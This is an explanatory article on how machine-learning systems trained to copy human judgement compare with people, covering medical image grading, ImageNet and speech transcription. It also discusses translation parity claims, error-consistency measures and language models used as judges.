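# How AI systems just below human level err when copying human judgement, and how long they take to surpass it

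## What it means to copy human judgement and to reach human level

Copying human judgement means training a machine to predict the answer a person would give, such as a label for a photograph, a grade for an essay, a choice between two summaries or a move in a game. Engineers use this method when people can give good answers but cannot write down the rule behind them. Much of image recognition works this way, and so does the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote.

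Some of these systems have come close to the skill of the people they copy, and some have passed it. When a machine is nearly as good as people, what does it still get wrong, and do people get the same things wrong? Once a machine built for a single task is close to human skill, how long does it take to become better than anyone? Answering either question requires first deciding what counts as right and which humans set the human level.

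### An example: grading photographs of the eye

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and give each photograph one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to give the same grades.

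The network was trained on more than 1.6 million photographs from 238,610 people, together with grades given by human graders. For each photograph, it produced a number between 0 and 1 for each possible grade, representing its confidence in that grade. The training procedure then slightly adjusted the network's millions of internal numbers to move its output towards the human's grade. If the graders habitually overlooked a certain kind of tiny bleed, the network would therefore tend to learn to overlook it too.

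The network outputs confidences, and someone must choose a threshold to turn them into decisions. A clinic that refers every patient with a confidence above 0.3 will catch more disease than one that uses a threshold of 0.6, but will also raise more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the five-grade scale, Krause and colleagues used kappa, which measures agreement between two graders after discounting what they would reach by chance. Their version penalises a three-grade disagreement more than a one-grade disagreement.

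All of these figures need a reference standard, which is whatever counts as the right answer when someone scores the system. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 fresh photographs separately and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Measured against that consensus, each specialist's own first grades had caught only 74.4% to 82.1% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the rest came to light only in discussion. The network reached a kappa of 0.84, against 0.82 to 0.91 for the individual specialists and 0.80 to 0.84 for three ophthalmologists, so the researchers put it on a par with individual doctors. (The specialists had an advantage, since they had written the answer key.)

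The choice of standard also affected how much progress the engineers could see. Sharper input images raised the network's AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but barely changed it when measured against the majority vote.

Whose judgement the system copies matters just as much. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* reports that a brain imaging classifier scored 0.90 when trained on neuroradiologists' labels and 0.76 when trained on labels from physicians who were not radiologists. These are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

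### Opinion as the right answer, and fact as the right answer

Whether a patient has retinopathy is a fact about the patient, but the right answer to some questions depends on human opinion. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a sentence has a given meaning, roughly, if the average person believes it does. Similarly, in content moderation, a post breaks a platform's rules if most of the paid raters, or a senior employee on reflection, would say that it does. A machine can still beat individual people at such tasks, by being more consistent than they are or by matching experts where they are amateurs. It cannot be more accurate than human opinion as a whole, because that opinion defines the right answer.

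Some researchers want human opinion to be used as the standard more widely. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that when the aim is a machine that resembles people, the labels should be the answers people actually give, including their disagreements and errors. It reports that people often disagreed with the answer key on common tests that have a single "correct" answer per question.

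When a medical question has a factual answer, the primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue samples, follow-up examinations, a different type of scan and the later course of the illness as ways to find it. The better standards tend to cost more and be less widely available, so many medical systems, including the eye-grading network, are judged against doctors' opinions about the facts. This means developers have checked the system against a particular group of clinicians and not against what happened to patients, a problem that *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes. A system may even look accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias, according to *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on assessing medical AI.

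In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) scored the same classifiers against both human ratings and patient outcomes. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each rated the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), and the researchers trained one classifier on each consultant's ratings. Each classifier had an F1 between 0.50 and 0.77 against its own consultant's ratings. The researchers then ran the classifiers on 2,600 records from a separate data set, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. A counted as correct for the patients who survived, and E for those who died.

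The classifiers that copied the consultants more closely were not reliably better at predicting patients' outcomes. The correlation between the two was 0.51 in the first test, but −0.51 in a later test that used five hours of readings per patient and a looser rule for turning ratings into outcomes. Eleven weak classifiers, each trained on 60 cases, are not enough to establish the correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that their dataset was small and unbalanced. The consultants had also answered the question "How ill is the patient?", which is not quite the same as predicting whether the patient would die or be discharged.

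### Why a machine better than people is hard to see

Suppose that a panel of doctors is wrong about 5 in 100 eye photographs, and that the panel's verdicts are used as the answer key. A machine that copies the panel perfectly scores 100, while one that is right about every photograph scores 95, because its answers are marked wrong on the 5 photographs the panel misjudged. A machine that copies the panel but makes 5 mistakes gets the same score.

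The problem also arises outside medicine. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, was a leading test of image recognition in the 2010s. A reader commenting on *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of machine skill at five tasks, noted that a perfect score on ImageNet means replicating human judgement perfectly.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show how to put limits on a system's accuracy against the truth when that accuracy can't be observed directly. They calculate the limits from the system's agreement with human labels, which can be counted.

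How often human annotators agree limits how often they can be right. If two annotators are each right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they agree at least p² of the time. So p cannot exceed the square root of their rate of agreement. One of the tests asked whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time, so the average annotator could be right at most about 88% of the time.

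The machine's rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label sets a lower limit on its accuracy. The best system on that test reached 91.9%. Because this is above the upper limit for the average annotator, Xu and colleagues certified the system as better than the average annotator, with confidence above 99.9%.

The floor assumes that where the combined label is wrong, the machine is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. This is somewhat doubtful for a system that learned by copying people, which may well repeat it. Xu and colleagues confirmed the assumption on two toy tasks (which colour, or which shape, is most common in a picture), but those networks had learned from computer-generated pictures with known contents. The researchers advise others to check the assumption against a small set of true answers. The certificate also covers only the average annotator,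 so a certified machine may still do worse than the best annotator.

When a question has a factual answer, an experimenter can set up a test in which that answer is known, but there is no equivalent experiment for the meaning of a sentence. Cunningham suggests either taking new photographs of dogs, instead of collecting ones in which people have already recognised a dog, or blurring old photographs. The experimenter could then test whether a classifier trained only on human labels finds dogs that people miss.

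### Which humans set the human level

Even when a task has a fixed answer key, reaching human level depends on which people the machine is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose ranking a machine by the percentage of people in a sample whom it outperforms on the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This gives "better than the median person" a definite meaning. "Better than the best person" is harder to define, because the top score in a sample depends on who happened to take part, and Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

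In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that the people sampled are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They would rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 scale, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred a level-2 question. A machine can then be placed above typical people and below the few who can answer the hardest questions, which a single "human baseline" cannot express. Nobody has tested the world's population, however, so the researchers rely on a language model's estimates.

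A single benchmark can measure "human" performance in different ways. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which machines had overtaken the human score. For a test of word senses, that score was the average of individual annotators' results. For six others, it was the majority vote of five paid workers on 100 questions, while the machines answered the whole test. The workers on one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Chess programs were held to a higher human standard, since they had to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

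Even when compared with a single specialist, a system can be better on one measure and worse on another. In *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, with a three-person panel as the standard, a system caught 98.0% of more-than-mild disease and a retina specialist caught 87.1%. The system correctly cleared 95.1% of the cases without it, and the specialist 97.0%. Which of them is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless referral.

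### Four grades of "superhuman"

Cunningham sorts claims of superhuman performance into four grades. Let *a* be the right answer to a question, *ā* the machine's answer and *âᵢ* the answer of person *i* out of *m* people. E[…] is the average over questions. For a claim to earn a grade, the machine's mean squared error, E[(a − ā)²], must be no larger than that grade's benchmark in the table.

| Grade | Benchmark | In words |
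| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | the average of the people's errors |
| Medium | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²] | the error of the people's average answer |
| Strong | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | the error of the best person over all questions |
| Super-strong | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | the error left if, on each question, whoever came closest had answered |

An invented case makes the differences visible. Three doctors and a machine count small lesions in three photographs.

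| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Doctor A | 23 | 40 | 54 | 15 |
| Doctor B | 23 | 49 | 60 | 30 |
| Doctor C | 26 | 34 | 69 | 51 |
| Average of the three answers | 24 | 41 | 61 | 6 |
| Closest doctor each time | 23 | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| Machine | 23 | 37 | 63 | 9 |

The machine's error is 9 and the doctors' errors average 32, so the machine earns the weak grade. It also beats Doctor A, the best of the three, so it earns the strong grade. It fails the medium grade, because averaging the doctors' answers cancels their opposite mistakes and leaves an error of only 6, and it fails the super-strong grade too.

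If Doctor A's counts were perfect, the average answer would barely change (its error would be about 6.3), but the best doctor's error would drop to 0 and the machine would meet only the weak grade. This is why Cunningham says that the medium and strong grades cannot be ranked. Despite its name, the super-strong grade does not guarantee the medium one either. If the truth is 20 and the doctors say 14, 23 and 23, their average is exactly right while the closest doctor is off by 3.

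"Superhuman" on its own fits the strong grade, which means better than the best person on the task. "Near-human" describes a machine that is within the human range, from beginners to the best person, but below the people it is compared with. Cunningham lists five mechanisms by which a copy can outdo the people it copies, and thinks imitation can easily reach every grade except the super-strong.

### Refinement, deployment and crossing time

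Two kinds of work improve a near-human system. One is refinement, which means finding and removing the system's errors on its existing task. For instance, Krause and colleagues raised the resolution of the network's input from 299 × 299 pixels to 779 × 779, because a microaneurysm, one of the earliest signs they looked for, could fill less than a pixel in the smaller image. They also used 3,737 photographs with consensus grades to choose between designs. With these and other changes, the AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986.

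Deployment engineering is the work of turning a system that does well in tests into one that is reliable, permitted and useful in the field. For a system that grades photographs of eyes, this includes choosing a threshold that suits screening, handling unreadable photographs and satisfying regulators. Burnell and colleagues say it is critical to test a system on the workflows in which people will use it, whatever its benchmark scores. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly.

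Crossing time is the time a system takes to get from one stated human level to a higher one. Forecasters have been interested in it since at least 2018, when AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published a list of open problems called *Promising research projects*. The group asked for data on how long machines took to get from the worst human performance to the average, and from the average to superhuman, in skills where they had already surpassed people.

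The same list gives a reason to study how long AI takes to cross the human range. Humans are vastly more successful than chimpanzees, though their brains are not so different. Some people infer that small design changes around the human level can bring disproportionately large gains, so AI might pass through that level quickly. Past crossing times can help test that inference, at least for single tasks, although researchers dispute how wide the human range is.

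The time AI takes to cross the range of human performance has so far varied widely between tasks. Image classifiers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Such figures are hard to produce because the evidence has gaps. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which tried to answer AI Impacts' question of how long the crossing takes for five tasks, found that developers had tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so there was little record of when a program passed the average player.

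Crossing times also depend only on how much a machine gets wrong, and graders with similar scores can make different kinds of errors. In the eye-grading test, the ophthalmologists' majority vote missed the consensus by two or more grades 36 times, 14 times on the severe side and 22 times on the mild side. The network missed by that much 56 times, and 53 of those grades were too severe. The engineers caused this skew by setting the thresholds for high sensitivity, so it is weak evidence of which photographs are difficult for the network. Totals also can't show whether machines and doctors misgrade the same photographs. That matters if a doctor is going to check the machine's work, because a checker who fails on the same cases adds little.

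## Do machines and people get the same cases wrong? Images, speech and translation

Researchers compare machines' and people's answers case by case to find out whether they make the same mistakes. They have done this most thoroughly for images. For speech and translation, they have argued more about whether machines had reached human level, though the answer also depended on which mistakes people looked for.

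### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, a measure of how much two decision-makers err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, not which wrong answer each decision-maker gave.

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 cases, and each is right on 90 of them.

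1. Count the cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose there are 86, so the observed agreement is 0.86.
2. Work out how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, this expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
3. Divide the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Here it is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22.

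A kappa of 1 means that the two err on exactly the same cases, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative kappa means that they overlap less than that. This kappa is closely related to the one Krause and colleagues used for eye grades.

Most of the 86% agreement comes from cases that both get right. The person and the machine in this example share three errors, where chance would give them one, and each makes seven errors alone. If the person checked the machine's work and judged each case as before, they would catch seven of its ten mistakes, compared with nine if the errors were unrelated.

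*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If the machine copies the person's result on some share of the cases, and on the rest is right or wrong independently with the same accuracy as the person, kappa equals the share it copies. In the example, that share is 22%.

This reading works only when the accuracies match. If a person is right on 75% of cases and a network on 54%, kappa cannot rise above about 0.56, even if the network gets every case wrong that the person does. A decider that never errs has a kappa of 0 with any decider that does. The measure is also noisy. In a simulation by Klein and colleagues, the margin was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. They recommend at least 1,000 cases, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. People rarely misidentify a clear photograph of a dog,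 so experimenters usually degrade the pictures to make them harder.

### Altered pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used pictures that people had sorted into 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair, after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. Some were line drawings, some were silhouettes, and some were cue-conflict pictures, in which a computer had given one object the surface texture of another. The researchers showed the same pictures to sixteen convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, all trained on ImageNet.

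The networks erred much like one another and hardly at all like people. These are some of the kappas for the cue-conflict pictures:

| Pair | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| One person and another (average) | 0.331 |
| People and ResNet-50, a widely used network | 0.068 |
| People and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| People and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

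Cue-conflict pictures probably exaggerate the difference between people and convolutional networks, because the networks rely more on texture. But the kappa between people and networks was also close to zero for line drawings, which have little texture. On silhouettes, the errors of networks that did better on ImageNet were more like people's. The opposite was true for ordinary photographs, though only two people had taken that test.

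A low kappa is more informative than a high one. Two decision makers that use the same method should fail on the same cases, so these networks were very probably not recognising objects as people do. A high kappa can occur even when the methods differ, since some pictures are hard for anybody.

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger comparison, with 90 people and 85,120 trials. The best models now beat people on most of the sets of distorted images, though the people saw each image only briefly. The models still made different errors from people, but training on more images often narrowed the difference. Klein and colleagues resampled these data to see how far the results could be due to chance. The gap between people and machines remained, but the ranking of 52 models by their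 likeness to people was much less secure, because no model could be reliably separated from its neighbours.

### Machines that learn from people's mistakes

A machine trained on human labels may learn the labellers' errors. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Online workers had labelled each photograph three times, and each set of labels was 82% to 83% correct. The researchers used thirteen methods to train classifiers on 40,000 of these photographs, then tested them on 10,000 others for which they had more accurate labels.

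All thirteen classifiers were more accurate than the people whose labels they learned from, scoring between 84.5% and 90.0%. (A later section explains how this is possible.) They also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and these often differed from the mistakes people made. This remained true when Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on different workers' labels or used different network designs. Most of the thirteen methods are designed to resist faulty labels, which may have removed some human errors, but ordinary training also reached 85.0%.

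Photographs that people disagreed about or took a long time over were harder for both people and machines, but photographs on which the machines' answers differed were much harder for machines and only slightly harder for people. People were more accurate than the machines where the machines had low confidence, and a simple scheme that combined people and machines beat people alone, machines alone and pairs of machines. Two machines work less well together because they share so many errors, which is also a problem when language models grade other language models.

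### Models of the 2020s

More recent models come somewhat closer to people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, returned to the human answers collected for the 2021 comparison and sorted the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They then compared three families of model:

- Convolutional networks erred fairly like people on mildly distorted pictures. On badly distorted ones the resemblance largely disappeared, and under heavy blur or noise their kappa with people was close to zero.
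- Vision transformers, a newer design, were often more accurate on clear pictures but made the least human-like errors on mildly distorted ones. On badly distorted pictures they were closer to people than the convolutional networks were.
- Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, were the most consistently human-like.

No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. The researchers also compared the wrong answers that people and models gave. On mildly distorted pictures, several models chose the same wrong category as people nearly as often as other people did, presumably because the distorted picture looked like something else. The vision-language models tested were from the generation of CLIP and BLIP, in the early 2020s, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

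Models trained on billions of web images have already been exposed to blur and similar damage, so *LAION-C* (2025) tested models and people on new distortions. The best models often did better than the best human observers, and their error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4 depending on the model. Some of the low values may reflect only the difference in accuracy.

The gap also appears in chart reading. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people and models on six tests. Every model's pattern of errors matched the human pattern far less closely than the patterns from two halves of the human sample matched each other.

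Machines do better at free description. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that older captioning models' descriptions of complex scenes were worse than the lowest-ranked human ones, while recent multimodal models describe such scenes much as people do. The scores, which came from measures based on Gemini and GPT, show that the recent models' descriptions are about as good as people's, but not whether people and models make mistakes on the same scenes.

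### How ImageNet got its human error rate

The most widely quoted human score in image recognition is an error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. It comes from one person.

The organisers of the ImageNet competition built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The labeller could choose five categories, and the answer counted as correct if one of them matched the official label. One person practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute and got 5.1% of those wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, got 6.8% of the same 1,500 wrong. Another person practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

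In February 2015 a Microsoft system reached an error rate of 4.94%, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts it as the first to beat humans at image classification. It beat the practised labeller by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, because a score based on 1,500 photographs has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The organisers also looked into why the practised labeller and GoogLeNet had failed. These are the shares of each one's errors that they put down to various causes:

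| Cause | Person | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling similar kinds apart, such as dog breeds | 37% | 7% |
| Not knowing that the right category was on the list | 24% | – |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 5% | – |
| Several objects in the photograph | 16% | 24% |
| A very small or thin object | 0% | 21% |
| A filter that altered colours or contrast | 0% | 13% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other abstract forms | 0% | 6% |

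The person struggled with the list of labels because it includes more than a hundred kinds of dog, and few people know them all. GoogLeNet had learned the list from a huge number of labelled examples, but it was worse than the person at using the rest of the scene to identify an object. For example, someone who sees a few feathers near a hand can guess that the hand is holding a quill.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a similar contrast in the errors of Microsoft's 2015 system, which failed on pictures that required context or abstract understanding, as with a spotlight. In a 2016 competition entry, the most common single cause of failure was a plainly wrong answer, usually on a photograph with motion blur or odd lighting. Photographs that people would also find hard were the least common cause. More than half of that system's apparent errors came from the labels and the scoring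 rules.

The practised labeller and GoogLeNet missed the same 30 of the 1,500 photographs. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 5. By the formula above, their kappa is about 0.30. For the 204 photographs that both people labelled, the kappa between the two people is only about 0.23. This comparison looks very different from the result for altered pictures, but it rests on a handful of errors, and mistakes in the answer key produced some of the overlap. Two of the five photographs that both people "missed" had the wrong official label.

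### ImageNet after the labels were checked

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which is used for testing, are wrong. Many other labels are correct but incomplete. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, but the original scoring accepts only one of these objects as correct.

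Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year making a fairer comparison for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They reviewed 40,000 photographs and recorded every correct label for each, with help from a dog-show judge on the hardest breeds. Five of the researchers then trained on the categories, wrote a 400-page guide to them and labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later collection gathered in the same way.

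The best person was right on 97.3% of the ImageNet photographs and the best model on 95.5%. All five people did better than the systems of early 2015, which were the first claimed to be superhuman. On ImageNetV2 the best model fell to 89.6%, while every person stayed within about one point of their earlier score. The participants had studied far more than an ordinary labeller would, so the models were being compared with dedicated amateurs at their best.

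The photographs that every person missed hardly overlapped with those that every model missed. All five people missed ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed 27, including 19 of objects such as a cup and a nail. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were missed by every person and every model.

Two years later, the models had improved. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one leading model, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 photographs. A panel of five inspected the photographs and debated the doubtful ones. The model had labelled one photograph "taxi", though the only visible hint was a yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what its taxis looked like and found that the model was right. The panel concluded that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes,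 because the answer was acceptable, the picture was ambiguous or the official label was faulty.

With the improved labels, Vasudevan and colleagues compared ViT-3B and a newer model, Greedy Soups, with the best of the five people from 2020, on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs which that person had labelled:

| | All photographs | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
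| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

ViT-3B leads overall by four photographs, and the person leads Greedy Soups on objects by about one. The review may also slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the panel had no reason to look at photographs where a model's answer matched a wrong label.

The remaining mistakes were partly of a kind once typical of people. About 78% of ViT-3B's were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. But the panel judged 41% of its mistakes to be "major", meaning that anyone who understood the categories would see that the answer was wrong. The model labelled some pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. It labelled another picture "dishwasher" although it contained none. Eight of the ten most similar pictures in its training data showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, so the model had apparently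 learned to associate the word with piles of dishes.

The researchers collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. The best of the other models they tried got 42 of them right. Scores on ImageNet as a whole are now of little use for judging who is ahead, because a strong model's score depends so heavily on the quality of the labels.

### Speech

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its software transcribed recorded telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. It measured the professionals' error rate at 5.9% of words on a standard set of calls. IBM used a more careful transcription procedure and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, so whether the software had reached human level depended on how carefully the humans transcribed.

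In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Microsoft researchers Stolcke and Droppo (2017) compared the errors of their most accurate system with those of people at a commercial transcription service. The words that each most often dropped, added or confused were largely the same, and speakers who were hard for the people to transcribe tended to be hard for the machine too. In an informal test, people shown examples of the errors could hardly tell which were the machine's.

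One notable difference was that the machine often confused "uh", which a speaker uses to fill a pause, with "uh-huh", which a listener uses to show attention. The two sound similar but have opposite functions in conversation, and people rarely mixed them up.

The evidence from speech therefore seems to support the idea that machines err like people more than the evidence from images does. However, the speech comparison is coarser. Two transcribers can make the same mistakes most often, and have trouble with the same speakers, while making their errors at different moments.

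Later systems sometimes invented sentences, which human transcribers are unlikely to do even when they are tired and mishear words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had trained on audio from the web. About 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and this happened more with speakers who paused for longer. The 2017 result applies to one system and one kind of telephone call, so it doesn't show how the automatic transcription now in everyday use compares with people on difficult speech.

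### Translation

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft made a similar claim in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual raters scored sentences one at a time, and Microsoft's system met the definition.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the claim again in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare the system's output with a human translation, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents. When the translators judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, but the difference was not significant. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%.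 For fluency, they preferred the human translation in both conditions.

The system's output was the same in each case, but some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. An app's name might change halfway through an article, or a pronoun might refer to the wrong person. Each sentence can be acceptable alone, so a rater who sees them one at a time can't notice the error. The original test therefore missed the kind of mistake that separated the machine from a professional translator.

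That verdict is also about a system that others have long since replaced. Kocmi and colleagues, who report on the field's main annual contest, concluded in 2024 that large language models had taken over but that translation was not yet solved. In their 2025 report, they called for an end to testing on easy texts. Current systems can take in a whole document at once, which removes one cause of the 2018 errors. The dispute is now about harder material.

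### How people misread a machine's errors

People mostly judge these systems from the few successes and failures they see, usually by drawing on what they know about other people. For example, a person who fails at simple arithmetic will probably fail at algebra too. AI researchers have long warned against applying this reasoning to machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites Marvin Minsky's remark that "easy things are hard", since seeing and walking proved harder to automate than chess.

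Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make this mistake, using 414 school mathematics problems. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an old model by then, answered 82% correctly against 67% for the average person, but its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It did worse than people on some problems that people found easy.

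The researchers then paid participants to predict whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a given problem. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as for a person. They then saw the result on a different problem and revised their estimate. They lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised it more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one, but neither adjustment was justified for this model.

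A further experiment showed how such beliefs can lead to fewer correct answers. Participants repeatedly gave problems either to a person or to the AI and learned whether each answer was right. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Over ten problems of each type, this would give about 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone.

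After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers. They seem to have inferred from its success on hard problems that it must be better at easy ones too. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", the figure fell to 15%, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

The cases people find hard are sometimes a good guide to the cases a machine will find hard. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, photographs that were hard for people were also harder for machines. The guide fails when people and machines find different cases hard, and a user who has seen only a few of a machine's answers can't easily tell whether they do.

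Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real failures. Parents in an earlier rating had found the two answers in each pair equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. In the researchers' example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. A recommendation for baby food is just as useless and much odder.

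Odd failures reduced trust 75% more than understandable ones, although the chatbot, Dewey, gave mostly very useful answers. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it.

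## Language models in place of human raters

Finding out whether a new language model writes better answers than an old one requires reading thousands of answers. Developers now often give this job to another language model, called a model judge. Its verdicts help decide public rankings. Developers also use them as rewards in training, so a judge's errors can affect how the next model behaves.

### How a model judge works

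A model judge receives a prompt containing an instruction, a question and one or more answers. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each grade. The model then writes a verdict, usually with a short explanation. In pointwise scoring, it grades one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it chooses the better of two answers or declares a tie.

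Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, but small variations in how the computers do the arithmetic can still change a verdict.

Researchers check a language model judge by comparing how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. For MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) puts agreement between people at 81%, while *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 63% because it counts ties. GPT-4 agreed with people on that test about as often as people agreed with each other.

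In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) made a broader comparison, using 5,003 gradings from seven public benchmarks. They tested three low-cost language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. They measured the human level by scoring each rater against the average of the others.

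On essays by people learning English, the human raters gave the exact grade 51.4% of the time and the best of the three language models 29.8%. On answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the language models scored between 65.0% and 71.6% and the human raters 55.4%. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, so a judge could do as well as these models by recognising ChatGPT's style alone.

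### Order, familiar writing and length

In a pairwise comparison, the model reads both answers as one long text, so their order can affect its judgement. Feng and colleagues tested this by showing each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A judge that ignores order should prefer the same answer both times. On 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed this test 25.3% of the time, a small Qwen model 44.4% and a small Llama model 76.2%. Random variation accounts for some of these failures. Stronger models do better, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, in which a single model had written all the answers. The usual precaution is to ask in both orders and combine the results.

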